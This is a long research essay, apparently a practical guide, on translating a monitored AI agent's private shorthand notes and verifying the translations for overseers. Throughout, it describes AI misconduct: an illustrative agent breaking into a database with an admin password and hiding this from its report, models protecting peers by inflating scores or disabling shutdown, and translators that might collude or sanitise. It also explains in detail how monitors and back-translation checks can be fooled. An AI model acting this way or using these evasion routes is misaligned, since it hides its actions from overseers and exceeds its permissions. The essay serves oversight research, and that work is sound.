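In *How much does a reasoning summary reveal?* (2026), Algaba, Carlon and colleagues studied how well summaries help readers predict whether a model's answer is correct. They compared readers with different levels of access (an "observability ladder"). *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benefit of seeing a summary or the full reasoning changed substantially with the reader's capability and whether it could see the original prompt. No single figure can therefore describe how much a summary reveals.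 Yeadon and colleagues also warn that a reader may predict correctness from other clues, such as how hard the question looks, without checking the reasoning.

Their own experiment tested whether telling a monitor the answer affects how well it checks the reasoning in AI-written solutions to physics problems. When a solution's answer was wrong, the researchers sometimes gave the monitor the true answer and sometimes told it that the wrong answer was known to be correct. This false assurance lowered the rate at which monitors flagged errors by 66 percentage points. It affected even capable monitors such as Anthropic's Fable 5, which flagged 83% of these solutions when it had no answer to compare with and 19% when it had the false assurance.

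A translator's summary might have a similar effect on the staff's reviewer, who may read the passages less critically if the summary opens with a claim that the agent followed all its instructions. The effect could be weaker, because the monitors in the experiment had been told to treat the answer as certain, while a reviewer can be told to distrust the summary. Still, this is one more reason to have the reviewer judge the passages before seeing any summary.

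### Telling mistakes from concealment

Any check the staff use will turn up some errors, so they need to know how many to expect from an honest translator. They can estimate this better from the harmless notes whose meaning they have worked out from the log than from error rates for ordinary translation, which are a poor guide to a shorthand that one agent developed over a few weeks.

Suppose the translator gets 5% of those notes wrong. If it is honest, and the incriminating notes are no harder to read, about one of the twenty should be wrong. The chance of five or more errors among the twenty would be roughly 1 in 400 if errors were independent, but they may not be. A translator that misreads the abbreviation for the customer database will get every note about it wrong, including all twenty. The staff should therefore check harmless notes that use the same abbreviation. If the translator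 gets those right, misreading the abbreviation becomes a less likely explanation for its errors in the incriminating notes.

Omissions may be common even in honest work. *IatroBench* (2026) scored the potential harm from omissions and from wrong or dangerous content in six models' answers to medical questions. Average harm from omissions ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, on a scale where an empty answer scored 4. Harm from wrong or dangerous content was below 0.5 for four of the six models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 for omissions and 0.16 for bad content. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 and 0.09, though 18 of its 125 answers were empty, which raised its omission score. The study did not test translation, and a Claude Opus model did the scoring. But if models also tend to leave things out when they translate, a deliberate omission will be hard to distinguish from a careless one.

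Asking a model to think harder may not solve this. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), GPT-4.1 wrote summaries for eight datasets. When it reasoned step by step first, its average coverage score fell from 19.2 to 17.5. The score measures overlap with the wording of reference summaries, so it only roughly indicates whether a summary includes the important facts.

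To check for softening, the staff can compare how the translator handles incriminating notes with how it handles harmless ones that use strong language. If the agent called a slow server "useless garbage" and the translator wrote "suboptimal", the translator tones things down in general. If it translated the insult accurately but turned a break-in into "stretched my access slightly", the softening is selective. The staff can also count the errors that make the agent look better and those that make it look worse. Ordinary misreadings should produce some of each, so 28 flattering errors out of 30 would indicate a slant. Either learned tact or deliberate concealment could cause it.

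The reviewer makes mistakes too, and a model from the translator's own family may judge the translator's work too leniently. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models misleading hints and had a monitor look for signs that they had followed them. In one case a model openly said it had relied on a hint, and the monitor excused this as reasonable. The monitor also raised many false alarms. For Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, they report that in 54.7% of cases the monitor raised a flag although the model had resisted the hint. Before acting on a reviewer's warnings, the staff should give it some translations they know to be accurate and count how many it flags.

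## Choosing the translator and controlling what it is told

If more than one reader passes the competence test, the staff have to choose one to translate all 2,000 passages. They also have to decide what to tell it, because it may translate the notes differently if it learns who wrote them or what may happen to the author.

### Six candidates

The scores below run from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). They are rough judgments because nobody has compared all six candidates on the same text.

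| Candidate | Fluency | Independence | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitored model, in the conversation where it did the work | 5 | 1 | It still has the context, but it would be handling its own earlier replies |
| A fresh copy of the monitored model | 4 | 2 | It writes the same way but doesn't remember the project |
| An earlier checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) | 3 | 3 | It may predate both the strange notation and any wish to conceal |
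| Another model from the same family | 3 | 2 | It shares much of the training, and perhaps the developer's habits of tact |
| A model from another developer | 2 | 4 | It has the least in common with the author, but may still protect it |
| A translator trained for the purpose | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | Both scores depend on which model the training starts from |

The more a translator shares with the agent whose text it translates, the more fluent and the less independent it tends to be. A model that learned to write as the agent does can guess what a shortened phrase means, but it probably also learned the agent's tact and any inclination the agent has to hide things. Memory of the original conversation also helps with translation while reducing independence. For example, the agent might know which database an abbreviation refers to because it broke into that database.

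The trade-off is weaker when the shorthand grew out of weeks of work on one project, because a fresh copy of the model has never seen it either, and an outside model that studies all 2,000 passages may read it nearly as well. If the shorthand developed during training, copies of the model have a real advantage. The staff should choose by test results and, when two candidates do about equally well, pick the more independent one.

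### Whether a model knows itself best

One argument for using the monitored model is that it may have information about itself that no outsider can get. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this the privileged access hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model with the right prompting or training can report on its internal computations in ways nobody could reliably match by studying its behavior.

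Two studies support the hypothesis. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained several models to explain what happens inside a target model. The target explained itself better than other models did, even when they were more capable, though it often needed that training first. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations were more useful for predicting what they would do next, even when the model from the other family was stronger.

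Other results point the other way. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on identical data about how one of them behaves, and the other model predicted that behavior as well as the model itself did. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behavior in nine tests. The predictions barely correlated with what the models did (0.04), though the correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. The same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behavior just as well (0.28).

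This dispute matters less for translation because the experiments measured what models know about their own workings and behavior, while a translator works from text in front of it. A copy may read the agent's shorthand well simply because it writes the same way. But the negative results are a reason not to ask the copy *why* the agent did something. It may give a generic account of how AI agents behave, which the staff could mistake for a memory or an insight.

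An overseer with access to a model's internals may be able to decode its reasoning without asking any model to translate. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025), researchers trained a model to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, then reconstructed the reasoning without using any knowledge of the cipher. Their main tool, the logit lens, turns a model's intermediate states into the words those states make most likely. The paper reports substantial accuracy, but ROT-13 is far simpler than a shorthand full of project-specific abbreviations.

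### When the text looks like the model's own

The strongest evidence against translating in the original conversation comes from Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate code and computer actions for correctness or risk. In the baseline condition, the user supplied the code or action in a new conversation. In a second, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced the code or action and rated it in a single reply.

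The researchers could check the ratings of software fixes by running the project's tests. They report AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a working fix gets a higher rating than a failing one. It was 0.99 in the baseline condition, 0.92 when the model rated its own earlier reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in one reply. The models overrated failing fixes, where an honest rating mattered most, more than working ones.

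The effect on decisions could be large. In one setting, instructions planted in the code had led the model to write a security hole. The model was five times as likely to approve the resulting code when the code appeared to be its own. In simulated office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

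When Khullar and colleagues presented the action in a new conversation and changed only the label, from "you wrote this" to "another model wrote this", a model's average rating typically moved by less than half a point out of ten. A fresh conversation is therefore better protection than a false or missing label. Giving a model more room to reason did not reliably help.

The bias mostly disappeared when the action placed in the model's earlier reply came from another model. In the test on software fixes, AUROC then stayed at 0.99. A developer who tested a self-checking model on another model's outputs would therefore overestimate its reliability. If the staff are considering using the agent as its own translator, they should test it on notes it wrote.

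These were short, simple tasks, and the models gave ratings rather than translations. Nobody has shown that a model softens a translation of its own notes to the same degree. Staff can easily avoid the risk, though, by pasting the notes into a new session.

### Favoring familiar work

Even in a new session, a model may be biased toward text that resembles its own. Researchers have studied this mainly in models that grade other models' answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than their quality explained, while two weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. GPT and Claude graders also favored other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral graders did not. In *UDA* (2025), the bias on one standard set of questions ranged from −38% to +90%, depending on the grader.

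Models may prefer their own text partly because they give higher scores to text they find predictable, as their own text necessarily is, according to work cited by Khullar and colleagues. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) adds that a grader that appears to favor its own model family may be judging correctly if that family's answers are better, so a study has to adjust for quality. It also cites a finding that graders favor models that behave similarly to them, which could include models from other developers.

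For translation, it matters most whether a model from the agent's own family can check it well. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested models on factual questions with misleading cues, such as a false claim that an authority supports some answer, and had a second model audit each one's judgment. With the false-authority cue, an auditor from the same family raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 66.5% to 74%. An auditor from another family did better on three of the four kinds of cue, but the best outside auditor depended on the cue. The staff can expect some benefit from a model in the agent's family and usually more from one outside it, though not from every outside model.

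### Protecting another model

A translator may also shield an agent that it did not write for and does not resemble. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by Yujin Potter and colleagues, put eight models in situations where doing a task properly would get another AI agent shut down. In one, the model had to score 20 of the other agent's outputs, and the company would retire the agent if the total was a failing score. The researchers had made the outputs bad enough to fail. Nobody asked the model to protect the agent. The model learned about their past work together from company files, a note in its instructions or a stored memory.

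All eight models sometimes protected the agent, for example by raising its scores or disabling the shutdown mechanism. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the agent before. Some models graded dishonestly only when they thought nobody was watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical. An overseer could respond to an open refusal but might not notice an inflated score, because it looks like any other score.

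The size of the effect is uncertain. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the models, found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20, and the original researchers also got different numbers when they reran that model. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, a separate experiment on four models, found three patterns: overriding the shutdown, refusing on principle, and complying fully. The original study's finding that every model protects its peers may therefore not hold for models in general.

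The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job over a bad score. The four models tested protected the employee about as much as they had protected the agent, which makes loyalty among AI systems a less likely explanation. Potter's team does not know the cause, but the possibilities it lists include role-playing and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training.

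If models protect anyone whom an honest report would hurt, using a translator from another developer won't solve the problem by itself. The staff should also keep the translator from learning what is at stake. A translator that sees only a page of shorthand has less reason to protect anyone than one that knows an agent's future depends on the translation.

### Training a model to report honestly

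The staff might instead use a translator trained to be honest. OpenAI has tried something similar with what it calls confessions. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model first answers and then writes a separate confession. Training rewards the confession for honesty regardless of how well the answer did, so the model loses nothing by admitting that it cheated. The paper reports that the trained models rarely failed to admit misbehavior. It also describes self-report fine-tuning, which taught models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models also became more willing to admit hidden objectives, though nobody had trained them to do so.

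Confessions are encouraging evidence that self-reports can improve, but using the method for translation faces two obstacles. First, a confession comes directly after the model's own answer, and Khullar and colleagues found the most lenient ratings in that arrangement. Second, to reward an honest translation, the trainers would need passages whose meaning they already know.

Dietz and colleagues instead added a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, to a model and trained it to review the model's answers honestly. The adapter is off while the model answers, so it can't change the answers, and is turned on only for the review. The model was a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in how its answers were scored, and to deny doing so. One quirk was a preference for answers that mention countries' populations in parentheses.

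The model never reported exploiting a quirk when it reviewed its own answers without the adapter. With the adapter, it flagged 96.6% of the affected answers and correctly cleared 95.3% of the clean ones. An ordinary copy of Llama-3.3-70B, which had never been trained on the quirks, flagged 46.1% of the affected answers and cleared 98.3% of the clean ones. It missed more than half of the affected answers because, unlike the model with the adapter, it had no information about what to look for.

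Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four prompts for each. Researchers had instilled the model's habit of denial. A model trying to keep a secret might resist the training, but this one gave no sign of doing so. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which usually only the developer has.

### Schulz's translator

In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz proposes training a translator for reasoning that people can't read. The method uses three models. R is the reasoning model whose text the overseer wants to understand. B is an older version of R, saved after it had learned to reason step by step in readable text but before the reinforcement learning that might have changed its language. T, the translator, starts as a copy of R.

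Training leaves R and B unchanged and proceeds as follows.

1. R receives a prompt and produces its reasoning and an answer.
2. T receives the prompt, R's reasoning and the answer, and writes its own version of the reasoning.
3. B receives the prompt and calculates how probable it finds T's version followed by R's answer.
4. T gets a higher reward the more probable B finds them, and reinforcement learning adjusts T accordingly.

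In logarithms, which turn the product of two probabilities into a sum, the reward is

log P_B(T's version | prompt) + log P_B(answer | prompt, T's version).

The first term favors language that B would use, so it rewards T for replacing R's strange notation with ordinary text. The second favors reasoning that leads to the answer R gave. Schulz expects the reward to discourage padding as well, because extra text makes the translation less probable without making the answer more likely. That holds if the trainers add up the log probabilities of all the words. If they use perplexity in its usual sense, which averages over words, T could improve its score by adding predictable filler.

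The reward does not include R's reasoning. T reads that reasoning but B never does, so T can score well with any plausible story that ends in the right answer. Schulz acknowledges that the reward may not reliably capture what R was thinking.

Suppose the agent that broke into the customer database answers with a report that all tests pass. Using invented numbers, an accurate translation that includes the break-in might score −60 on the first term, because B assigns a break-in a low probability, and −2 on the second, for a total of −62. A story about generating extra test records might score −40 and −3, for a total of −43, so T would learn to tell that story. If the answer were instead the command that opened the database, the innocent story would explain it poorly, and the accurate translation might total −63 and the innocent one −70. The reward therefore encourages accuracy about what the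 agent visibly did much more than accuracy about anything the answer doesn't reveal.

Schulz mainly worries that T will collude with R. Because T starts as a copy of R, it may share R's tendency to conceal some of its reasoning, and it might sabotage its own training to avoid revealing that reasoning. He suggests that T's inability to reason before it writes could help, because reporting what R was thinking may be easier than inventing a false account. He also suggests giving T the internal states that R computed while processing its own text, so that T can use more than the text itself.

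T could instead start from B, which may never have acquired a tendency to conceal. But B can't interpret R's notation either, so T would have to learn it from scratch under a reward that never compares its translation with the original. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports a similar drawback in related work on reading a model's internal states, where an interpreter usually works better when it starts from the model itself than from another model.

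Nobody appears to have published a test of Schulz's proposal. The closest evidence is the Dietz experiment, which suggests that a reader built from a concealing model can still be useful. But its adapter trained on reviews written by a stronger outside model that had seen how the researchers induced the misbehavior, so it had examples of honest reviews to imitate, which Schulz's T would not have.

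### What to tell the translator

Whichever candidate the staff choose, most of the protection costs little. They could start with an instruction like this:

> Below are 50 numbered segments in an abbreviated notation, in their original order. Translate each into plain English without adding or leaving out anything, and keep the wording as strong as the original. Put guesses in angle brackets. Give every number its own entry, even if the segment repeats an earlier one. If you can't translate a segment, write "cannot translate" and quote the part you can't read.

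The instruction leaves out who wrote the notes and why anyone wants them translated. The staff should also remove signatures, file names and project records that would reveal this, since the models in the Potter study could learn about their peers from files they found during the task. Hiding authorship won't fully work if the translator recognizes the style, and work that Khullar and colleagues cite found that GPT-4 can recognize its own writing. A translator that knows nothing about the project will also understand the notes less well. A short glossary of product names and ordinary technical terms can supply some of the missing context without identifying the author.

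Each batch should go into a fresh session as material from the user. The session should have no connection to the agent's earlier conversations or to any channel where agents leave messages for one another. Batches of 50 passages are small enough for a person to review, and the staff can still attach all 2,000 for reference.

A simple program, not the translator, should divide the notes into segments and number each statement, since one passage may contain several. The program can then reject any batch that has a missing number or a merged entry such as "412–415: routine checks".

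A dishonest translator can use the "cannot translate" option to withhold a segment it understands. The staff should send every segment marked that way to a second reader and check where these segments occur. If the translator translates an abbreviation in thirty routine notes but marks it "cannot translate" in a note written just before the agent opened the database, the staff should ask another candidate to translate all the notes that use it.

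The staff should keep the original notes where neither the agent nor the translator can change them, along with a checksum, a short code that stops matching if anyone alters the file. They should store each translation next to its numbered source segment, with the translator's name and version and the exact instruction it received. Without the source, nobody can check the translation later or replace it if a better translator becomes available.

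## Translating the rendering back

The staff now have an English translation stored next to each numbered note. They can test it by *back-translation*, which means giving only the English to a second model, asking it to translate that into the agent's shorthand, and comparing the result with the original note.

In symbols, x is the source and T is the translator, so the rendering is

y = T(x).

A back-translator B then produces

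x' = B(y),

and the check compares x' with x. If T left the break-in out of y, B should have nothing to rebuild it from, so x' should come out different from x.

### A method from survey research

Back-translation became popular among researchers who needed the same questionnaire in several languages. A psychologist who can't read Finnish can't judge a Finnish questionnaire, but can read a translation of it back into English. Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, call Richard Brislin the "father" of the method. For *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970), Brislin had 94 bilingual people at the University of Guam, representing ten languages, translate or back-translate six essays. He judged whether two versions were equivalent by comparing their meanings or by predicting whether people would respond to them in the same way.

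Back-translation spread to marketing, nursing and educational testing (Tyupa, 2011, *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool*). *Cross-cultural adaptation of health-related quality of life measures* (1993) recommends it for medical questionnaires. Lancaster University's *Back-translation* describes a version in which an independent linguist translates the text back into the original language, and the team repeats the process until the meanings converge.

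Many specialists distrust back-translation as a test of quality. Ozolins, Hale and colleagues, in *Translation and back-translation methodology in health research*, complain that health researchers often adopt it uncritically. Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, went through the records of a large European survey from 2012. She had more people compare the same originals and back-translations, and they did not consistently find the same flaws. She also had native speakers check the translations directly. Their checks showed that back-translation had found some real problems but had also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many problems.

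Behr and Hanke give an example of each result from the German questionnaire. "Campaigning" for a charity came back as "election campaigning", which exposed a real mistake. "A club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation", which looked suspicious although the translation was acceptable. "Downhearted and depressed" came back as "low and depressed", which looked fine even though the German word, *depressiv*, suggests the illness more than a bad mood. The back-translator hid the difference by choosing the original English word.

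Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, was even more critical of using the method to judge translation software. He had each of five free online systems translate four texts of about 100 sentences each and then translate them back, and he scored both translations. On BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference text, the correlation between the two scores was −0.04. On another measure of overlap, it was 0.61, which he still considered too low to be useful.

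Somers blamed the systems' habit of translating word for word when a sentence was too hard. One system turned "tit for tat" into "melharuco para o tat", which is meaningless in Portuguese, and then turned that back into perfect English. A bad round trip is also hard to interpret, because the error could have come from either translation. Somers warned that he had used only automatic scores, and that human ratings might give a different result.

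### What round-trip scores predict

Later studies have been more favorable. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) cites work by Aiken and Park which found that round-trip quality correlates with one-way translation quality when people do the rating.

Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, improved the automatic scores by comparing meaning instead of wording. They turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and measured how close the original was to its round-trip translation. Their scores agreed with human judgments better than the scores from systems submitted to a 2019 competition, and the choice of back-translator made little difference.

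*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) reports the highest figure, a rank correlation of 0.94 between models' round-trip scores and their ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers. The paper also argues that modern systems no longer leave difficult words untranslated, a problem that undermined round trips with older software. But the correlation is based on only six models (three models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning), and LMArena's users rate answers to all sorts of requests, not just translations.

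These scores are more useful for choosing a translator than for checking a single note. Somers had already suggested that an average over a long text might reflect a system's general quality even though the result for any one sentence could not be trusted. Twenty sanitized notes could therefore go unnoticed despite a good average, as they did with the 99% score. The systems in these studies also had no apparent reason to hide anything.

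### One note, four outcomes

Suppose the agent's note about the customer database reads `td- ; cdb !! ; in:adm ; cp 400 ; rpt 0`. In order, the five segments mean that the test data is too thin, that the customer database is off limits, that the agent got in with the admin password, that it copied 400 records, and that it wants this left out of the report. Back-translation could go in any of these ways:

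| Outcome | English given to B | Shorthand that comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and matching | "Test data too thin. Customer database is off limits, but I got in with the admin password and copied 400 records. Leave this out of the report." | `td- ; cdb !! ; in:adm ; cp 400 ; rpt 0` |
| Faithful but reworded | The same accurate translation | `few tst ; cust-db nogo ; adm login ; took 400 ; keep off rpt` |
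| Sanitized and exposed | "Test data too thin. Copied 400 records from the customer database." | `td- ; cdb ; cp 400` |
| Sanitized yet matching | The same sanitized translation | `td- ; cdb !! ; in:adm ; cp 400 ; rpt 0` |

The reworded note is a false alarm, much like "collective" and "federation" in the survey. The check works in the exposed case, because the shorthand that comes back is missing the warning, the password and the request for secrecy. The dangerous case is the sanitized translation that still appears to the staff to match perfectly, because they will rely on English that doesn't mention a break-in.

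This can happen if B knows or guesses what T left out. If B is T working in the same conversation, it can copy the original note. A different model could do the same if the staff gave it all 2,000 notes for reference, as they may have done for T. B might also guess the marks `!! ; in:adm` if they nearly always follow `cdb` in the agent's notes. A model trying to write natural shorthand may add them without intending to cover for anyone.

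A perfect match proves only that B(T(x)) = x, meaning that y and whatever information B already has are together enough to recover the note. It doesn't show whether a person who reads y will learn what the note means, which is what the staff want to know.

So B must not be T, and it must work from y alone, without seeing x. It should also be as independent of T as the staff can manage, for the same reasons that applied to choosing T. B has to learn the shorthand before it can write it, so the staff can give it a short glossary and some examples from harmless notes whose meaning they worked out from the agent's log. They shouldn't use T's translations as examples, because B could learn T's euphemisms and reverse them perfectly.

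Instructions to B can reduce guessing. For an experiment they were planning, Behr and Hanke wanted back-translators to produce a "documentary translation", one that makes no improvements. Models may be able to follow such an instruction. Skorobogat and colleagues report that when models were told to translate faithfully, they reproduced awkward phrasing instead of smoothing it over. Their tests covered idioms, ambiguous words and confusing sentences, but not passages with something missing.

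The staff can also measure how often B guesses. They could take accurate translations of 50 harmless notes, delete one statement from each, and have B translate them back. If B restores the missing statement in 15 of the 50, comparing the back-translation with the original could miss about 30% of similar omissions. The rate may differ for incriminating statements, but B is clearly unsuitable if it often fills gaps in harmless notes.

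### When the overseer can read neither version

A survey researcher compares two texts in a language they know. Burkert et al. and Skorobogat et al. both treat this as a major advantage of round trips, since the judge only has to compare English with English. The staff don't have this advantage, because the English is in the middle of their round trip and the two texts they need to compare are both in shorthand.

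B also has to write in a language that exists only in one agent's notes. Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between how well models translate a language and how much of it was likely in their training data. Skorobogat and colleagues sent texts through chains of four languages and back to English. Their best model, Gemini 3 Flash, produced acceptable results for 97% of the texts when all the languages were common online, but only 59% when the chain included languages with little text available. The next best model's rate on the harder chains was 32%. B may therefore make many mistakes even when T has made none.

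The staff could compare the two pieces of shorthand in several ways. The table applies each one to the three outcomes that cause trouble.

| Comparison | Faithful but reworded | Sanitized and exposed | Sanitized yet matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many of the note's eight marks come back | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| How many of its five segments come back | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Embedding distance between x and x' | Small, if the embeddings work on shorthand | Larger, on the same condition | Zero |
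| Translate x' into English and compare that with y | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees |

Counting matching marks is a simple form of string comparison that needs no reader. Like BLEU, it can penalize differences in wording that don't change the meaning. Here it scores the sanitized translation twice as high as the faithful one because B happened to choose different abbreviations for the faithful version.

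Embeddings should cope better with rewording, and *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* (2021) also proposes them for this purpose. But Moon and colleagues' results come from ordinary human languages. An embedding model that was not trained on the agent's notes has no basis for linking `!!` to "off limits" and may treat it as stray punctuation. One missing statement may also make little difference to the embedding of a long passage, so the staff should compare short segments.

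Counting segments is a crude check, but in this example it distinguishes the faithful rewording from the omission. It works only if B keeps to one segment per statement, so the staff should put that in B's instructions. T can defeat the count by softening a statement instead of dropping it. For example, "No need to mention it" would keep the last segment but make the request for secrecy sound innocent.

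Translating x' into English gives the staff two texts they can read, but comparing them can't detect an ordinary omission. If T left the password out of y, it will normally be missing from x' and from the new English version too, so the two English texts will agree. Their agreement shows only that B and the second translator translated accurately.

This comparison does work when B has restored the missing content, because the break-in is then back in x' and an honest translation of x' will contradict y. But anyone who can translate x' can also translate x, which is simpler and doesn't depend on a lucky guess by B. A capable second reader is more useful for investigating alarms. Staff can show this reader x and x' side by side and ask whether they differ in meaning or only in wording.

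A sensible routine would be to count segments in every note, have a program look for missing names and numbers, and send the mismatches to the second reader. The staff should decide in advance what counts as a mismatch, since the people in Behr's study were inconsistent about it. They should also run the routine on harmless notes with accurate translations to see how many false alarms B produces. Sending a note around the loop several times is a separate test, mainly for text that only the monitored model can read.

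### What back-translation catches and misses

Back-translation is best at finding omitted segments and lost details. If T turns "copied 400 records" into "copied some records", B can only guess the number, and the same is true of a lost file or account name. Sometimes the staff won't need B for this, because `400` is the same in the shorthand and in English, so a program can search for it in both. Invented filler should also stand out, because a story about generating 400 new test records would probably translate back without `cdb` or `in:adm`.

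Back-translation is poor at detecting consistent relabeling. Suppose T calls the customer database "the shared resource" in every note, harmless or not. If B learned the shorthand from T's translations, it will turn "the shared resource" back into `cdb` every time. Searching the translations for inconsistent wording would find nothing either, so the staff would need other evidence, such as the agent's log.

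T and B can also share a euphemism without communicating. T might translate `in:adm` as "used elevated access". If B learned similar office language in training, it may translate that back to `in:adm`, even though a person reading the English could easily think the agent had permission. The survey translators made the same kind of mistake with *depressiv*.

Small changes to who did what can also go undetected. If T writes that the administrator got into the database, B might return `adm:in` instead of `in:adm`. A program that ignores word order would accept this, and BLEU counts matching words even when they are somewhat out of order.

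Meaning hidden in the choice of words is even harder to detect. With a code like the eight similar adjectives described earlier, B would have only a one in eight chance of picking the agent's word at random. The mismatch would look like harmless rewording, so any comparison that accepts synonyms would miss it. Back-translation doesn't help with burial either.

### Training on the round trip

Researchers also use round trips to train translators. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for human languages with little training text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders, or NLAs, start with two copies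 of the model. The verbalizer (T) turns an activation x into a description in words, y, and the reconstructor (B) uses only y to produce x', its reconstruction of the activation. Training minimizes the average of ‖x − x'‖². The NLAs evaluated in the paper recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Unlike the reward Schulz proposed for a translator, this one depends directly on how accurately the original is reconstructed. But T and B now learn together, so they could develop a private code, and the objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. Some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers dealt with this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries written by Claude. They then checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction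 got only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Even so, a good reconstruction doesn't prove that a description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained one NLA normally and started another on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. The normal NLA recovered 70% of the variation and the other recovered 68%, although 99.3% of the latter's claims were still implausible at the end of training. A few accurate details, such as the last word of the text, may have been enough for the reconstructor. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, but according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, it was right about general topics only about 64% of the time and about specific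 quotes or numbers 24% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to check individual claims by deleting each one and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims made it worse than deleting false ones on average, but the results were too noisy to show whether any one claim was true. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking important findings by other methods.

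## Comparing independent translations and sampling passages for human review

Back-translation leaves the staff comparing two pieces of shorthand that they can't read. If several models translate the same notes into English instead, the staff can read and compare the translations. When two translations differ, the staff can ask a person who reads the shorthand which one is right. That person should also check some passages where the translations agree, because the models may all have made the same mistake.

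### The procedure

The translators should come from different developers. Each should receive the same numbered segments and instruction in a separate session, so that none has access to another's work. A program can then line up the results by segment number.

For each segment, the staff or another model fill in a short form: what happened, who did it, how much was involved, whether it was allowed and what the writer intended. If a model does this, the staff can easily check its work, because the translations and the form are all in English. For the note about the customer database, the form might look like this:

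| | Fresh copy of the agent | Outside model 1 | Outside model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Copied records | Logged in and copied records | Copied records |
| Who did it | The agent | The agent | The agent, after an administrator let it in |
| Quantity | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Permission | Not mentioned | Off limits | Off limits |
| Intention | Not mentioned | Keep it out of the report | Nothing to report |

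The translators agree that the agent copied 400 records, but disagree on how it got in, whether it was allowed to, and whether it meant to hide the copying. The staff send this passage to a reviewer, along with a random sample of passages whose forms match.

A similarity score would be quicker than a form, but it doesn't separate errors from harmless differences in wording. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, used one on translations from Pali, the classical language of Theravada Buddhist scripture. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 each translated 1,700 passages. The researchers turned every translation into an embedding and measured its distance from the average embedding of three published human translations. A score of 1 meant a translation was about as far from that average as the human versions typically were. Of the 6,800 translations,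 1,203 scored above 1.5, and a panel of three other models judged those. Of those scoring between 1.5 and 2, about 80% were acceptable variations and 7.9% contained major errors. Of those scoring above 3, 51.6% contained major errors. The most common kinds included omissions, actions assigned to the wrong agent, invented additions and mistakes about negation. A form with separate entries should expose most of these.

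*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) gives a reason for caution about using disagreement between translations to find errors. Three models translated 15,493 Pali passages, and disagreement among them helped only secondarily to predict which translations were wrong. Scores from a panel of stronger models, which compared each translation with the Pali, worked best. Metzger measured disagreement as distance between embeddings, which can miss small changes, so a form might do better. But the result would also make sense if the three models tended to make the same mistakes.

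### Handling disagreements

Settling disagreements by majority vote can discard the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, fewer than the best single model (90.5%). Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they could easily outvote a model that was right.

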